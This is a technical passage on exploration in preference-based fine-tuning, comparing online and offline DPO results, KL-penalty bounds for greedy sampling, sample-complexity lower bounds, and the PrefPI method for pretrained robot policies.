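Kim and colleagues tested online DPO on summarisation, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a larger reward model as the judge. In online training, the policy wrote new responses in each of five rounds and the judge labelled them. Offline training made five passes over the first round's data. Over five runs of each, the online policy kept improving, while the offline policy levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

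They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback for three rounds or three passes, with two training losses. One of them, preference distillation, resembles DPO but trains on the reward model's predicted probability that one response is better, instead of a yes-or-no label. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | DPO | Preference distillation |
|---|---|---|
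| None | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Offline, three passes | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| Online, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.9% |
| Online, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.4% |
| Online, round 3 | 45.4% | 44.0% |

Online DPO finished 4.2 points ahead of offline DPO, but it also received new labels in every round while offline DPO reused old ones. Its advantage could therefore come from more labels as well as fresher responses. Offline DPO still achieved more than two-thirds of the total improvement, so the starting model's responses contained much of the useful information.

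The experiment did not test an exploration bonus. Earlier results suggest that such a bonus adds less than moving from offline to online training does. SELM and COPO, for example, finished only about two points ahead of online DPO on Llama-3-8B, although the numbers are only roughly comparable because the starting models and judges differed. In the SEA experiments and those of Asghari and colleagues, exploratory training did best, followed by passive online training and then offline training.

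Passive exploration can also weaken during training. REBEL, an algorithm that trains the policy to match differences in reward, penalises departures from the previous round's policy instead of from the original reference model. Kim and colleagues point out that the effect of the reward then accumulates. After $K$ ideal rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

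If two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 2 and 1, then with β = 1 the better one has a probability of 73% after one round and 99.3% after five, so the policy soon stops producing the other for comparison. In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. A corrected version that subtracts the reward the policy has already absorbed kept improving and reached 44.1%.

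### Why a KL penalty can make greedy sampling enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives another reason to expect that no bonus is needed. In each round, its algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model, fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far, and adopts the best policy for that reward model. The algorithm is greedy because it treats the current estimate as correct, although the policy still samples responses at random.

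As mentioned earlier, this works because the KL penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ in the formula for the best policy is between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. So is $Z(x)$, which is the average of that factor. The ratio between the two policies must therefore satisfy

$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

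If the best policy writes a response 10% of the time, the reference model must write it at least $0.1e^{-1/\beta}$ of the time. At β = 1, that is 3.7%, so sampling from the reference model will soon produce examples. With enough data, the samples will include all the responses needed to learn the best policy, without deliberate exploration.

For greedy sampling, the bound on the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$, but it also contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Wu and the same colleagues later analysed an optimistic algorithm, discussed in the section on training objectives. For the ordinary KL penalty, the corresponding factor in their bound is only $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this is 10, compared with about 22,000 for greedy sampling. Both are upper bounds, so greedy sampling might do better than its bound, but the theory doesn't show that it needs as few comparisons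 as the optimistic algorithm.

The offline version has an even larger factor, $e^{2/\beta}$. At β = 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the theorem requires about 800 billion comparisons, even with perfect coverage of the reference model and not counting a further logarithmic factor.

Restricting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 also matters because, under the Bradley–Terry model, it prevents any response from beating another more than about 73% of the time. For a correct answer to beat an incorrect one 99% of the time, their rewards must differ by about 4.6. If the reward range is $R_{\max}$, the limit on the probability ratio becomes $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, which is about $10^{20}$ when $R_{\max} = 4.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

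The paper's experiments can't show what happens in such cases. They use six fixed actions, linear models with five-dimensional inputs, and β = 1. Greedy sampling did nearly as well as optimism, with a slightly larger total shortfall as training went on. But if the reference policy chose all six actions equally often, the probability ratio would keep every action's probability above 6% under any optimal policy. About 50 samples would almost certainly include any given action, so there would be no rare actions to discover. Experiments with six actions also can't show how a learner would search among $10^{541}$ possible responses.

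### When is a rare response worth finding?

The KL penalty makes learning easier partly by making rare responses less valuable. Suppose the reference model writes a brilliant answer with probability $10^{-9}$. That answer has reward 1 and every other answer has reward 0. We can calculate the best policy exactly:

| β | Best policy's probability of the brilliant answer | Gain over the reference model |
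|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 0.000002 |
| 0.05 | 33% | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | Almost 100% | 0.59 |

The last column includes the KL penalty. By this measure, a learner that never finds the answer loses almost nothing at β = 0.1, because even a learner that had found it would hardly ever produce it. At β = 0.02, a learner that never finds it loses most of the achievable reward.

This explains how greedy sampling can be provably enough even though nobody can draw 3 billion samples. When the penalty is strong, a model can do well on the objective without producing the rare response. Weakening the penalty makes that response necessary, and the constant in the greedy guarantee becomes enormous. A developer therefore has more reason to explore deliberately when trying to get a model to discover something new, such as an unfamiliar proof, than when trying to make ordinary answers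 a little more polite.

### Few labels, many samples

XPO's guarantee avoids this dependence on the reference model's coverage, but it bounds only the number of comparisons. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, also count the samples that a learner must draw from the language model, and prove that this number must be large when coverage is poor.

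Recognizing a correct proof can take far less work than producing one. A mathematician might need only one look to see that a proof is correct, so a single label is enough to identify it. But if the model writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts, it has to generate about a billion samples, on average, before there is a correct proof to label.

Their lower bound makes this precise for policies of the form Kim and colleagues analyze, $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\theta^\top\phi/\beta}$. The learner can choose any weights θ and draw responses from the resulting policy, but it sees a response's features only after drawing it. One hidden response has a high reward, but the reference model rarely generates it. Every other policy also rarely generates it unless its weights point almost exactly in the right direction.

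The learner then has two options. It can guess directions until one works, which takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features $d$. Or it can draw from the reference model until the hidden response appears, which takes roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient $C$. Unless it labels at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of samples is at least proportional to

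$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C\right\}.$$

The result is more useful for explaining why rare responses are hard to find than for predicting how many samples it takes to find them. With 4,096 features, the first two terms are equal at β = 1/16, where both are about 3,000. No other β gives a larger minimum, so for a model of that width the bound is never much more than a few thousand samples. It therefore doesn't prove that finding a response with a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes a billion samples. The construction also makes the hidden response's features useless for finding it, whereas real language models may learn from partly correct answers.

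### Spending samples to save labels

Foster and colleagues also propose an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses few labels and needs a number of samples close to what their bound requires. It works in two phases:

1. The reference model writes many pairs of responses. The algorithm asks for feedback on a pair only if the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that earlier pairs cover poorly. It measures this with the elliptical bonus described earlier.
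2. The algorithm fits a reward model, then draws responses from the reference model and keeps each with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. It ignores the predicted reward where the features are still poorly covered. People judge the responses it keeps, and the reward model improves.

In the first phase, most pairs soon resemble earlier ones, so the number of labels stays limited however many responses the model writes. The number of samples grows in proportion to $C$, but the number of labels doesn't depend on it. The main version uses numerical rewards, though Foster and colleagues say it extends readily to comparisons.

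After training, the final policy also draws answers from the reference model and rejects most of them, so each answer to a user can take roughly $C$ attempts. This would be acceptable for $C = 10$ but not for $C = 10{,}000$, unless developers could train an ordinary model to imitate the selected answers.

Changing the training objective, as XPO does, avoids this burden after deployment. However, Foster and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about hard logic problems, methods that explore only with policies of the form above can't always be efficient in both labels and computation. In their construction, nearly every such policy repeatedly produces a useless response, and finding one that doesn't requires solving a hard logic problem. This is again a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that XPO fails on ordinary text.

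Working in smaller steps can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a good response requires 30 decisions in a row, and the model makes each one correctly half the time. The probability of getting the complete response right is about $10^{-9}$. But if the learner can tell after each decision whether it was right, and can reset and retry when it was wrong, it needs only about 60 attempts in total.

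Foster and colleagues prove a version of this for an algorithm that returns to partial responses and learns which are promising. The amount of computation it needs depends on the worst probability ratio for a single token instead of for a complete response. The proof also assumes that a simple function of the features can predict how promising each partial response is. The practical difficulty is therefore judging partial responses accurately, which is the credit assignment problem from the section on tokens.

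### A pretrained robot policy

Control methods such as PEBBLE differ from language-model training in two ways, because their actions are continuous and their policies start with random weights. Pretrained robot policies separate these differences because they have continuous actions but don't start with random weights. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with policies that can already complete a task and uses preferences to change how they do it, for example by lifting an object higher. The largest policy, PI0.5, takes images and a written instruction and turns random noise into movements step by step.

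In each round, the policy generates a few dozen trajectories, and the algorithm selects the preferred 40% or so. In simulation, a program makes this selection by a measure such as height. The model then learns to imitate both the preferred trajectories and all the successful ones so far. When it generates a new movement, it exaggerates the difference between the two:

$$v=v_{\text{all}}+w\,(v_{\text{preferred}}-v_{\text{all}}).$$

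Each $v$ is the direction in which the model would adjust the movement, and $w$ is 5 for PI0.5. As a simplified example, if the successful trajectories lift an object by 10 cm and the preferred ones by 11 cm, the next policy's target is 15 cm. This technique, classifier-free guidance, can produce behaviour that none of the selected trajectories contain, even though it doesn't look for novelty or uncertainty.

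A real robot arm was first trained on 100 demonstrations. Three rounds with 150 judged trajectories then raised its lifting height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. Training for other preferences made the arm 1.8 times as fast and its throws 4.5 times as long. Success rates stayed above 90% in most rounds.

Rho and colleagues report that the initial lifting heights on the real arm had a standard deviation of 27.2% of the mean, or about 2.9 cm. If the heights were normally distributed, the new behaviour, a lift above 19.8 cm, would have occurred about once in 1,100 attempts. Sampling could have found such a lift within a few thousand attempts, but at about 20 seconds each, these would have taken most of a day.

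In simulation, the lifting height rose by 65% over eight rounds, while the initial standard deviation was only 6.8%. The same calculation gives a probability below $10^{-20}$. Real distributions may have fatter tails, but lifts this high were probably still far beyond what repeated sampling could produce.

A comparison on three more simulated tasks supports this. All methods received the same number of judged trajectories, and each result is an average over five runs. Repeatedly imitating the preferred trajectories, without guidance, hardly changed the policy. DPO changed it less than PrefPI did. FDPP, which trains a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning, beat PrefPI on one task but did worse on the other two, even though it collected about twice as many trajectories.

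When the desired behaviour was already common, guidance had no such advantage. Rho and colleagues also started with policies that completed their tasks about half the time and preferred successes to failures, and plain imitation did as well as PrefPI or slightly better. The sampling calculation predicts this, since at $p$ = 0.5 almost any small batch contains good examples.

The variety of the pretrained policy mattered too. Rho and colleagues trained two PI0.5 policies on 100 artificial demonstrations each, all centred on a lifting height of 15 cm. One set ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm and the other from 14 to 16 cm. Over three runs, PrefPI steered the more varied policy to about 24 cm with more than 85% success. It steered the less varied policy to only about 20 cm, and success fell to roughly 50%.

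Pretraining therefore changes the exploration problem even when actions are continuous. These robots don't need to move randomly before the first comparison, and imitation is enough when good behaviour is already common. In this respect they are more like pretrained language models than like PEBBLE's untrained agents.

But continuity still seems important for reaching behaviour that the initial policy never shows. In the idealised version that Rho and colleagues analyse, guidance only reweights trajectories that the current policy might produce. With 40% of 40 trajectories selected and $w$ = 5, one round can make a trajectory at most about three times as likely, and eight rounds can make it at most about 10,000 times as likely. This is far too little to explain the simulated lifts. The network must have extrapolated from slightly higher lifts to much higher ones, which is plausible for smooth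 movements. For text, there may be no way to extrapolate from slightly better proofs to a new idea. *PrefPI* doesn't vary whether actions are discrete, so it can't show which of the two differences matters more.
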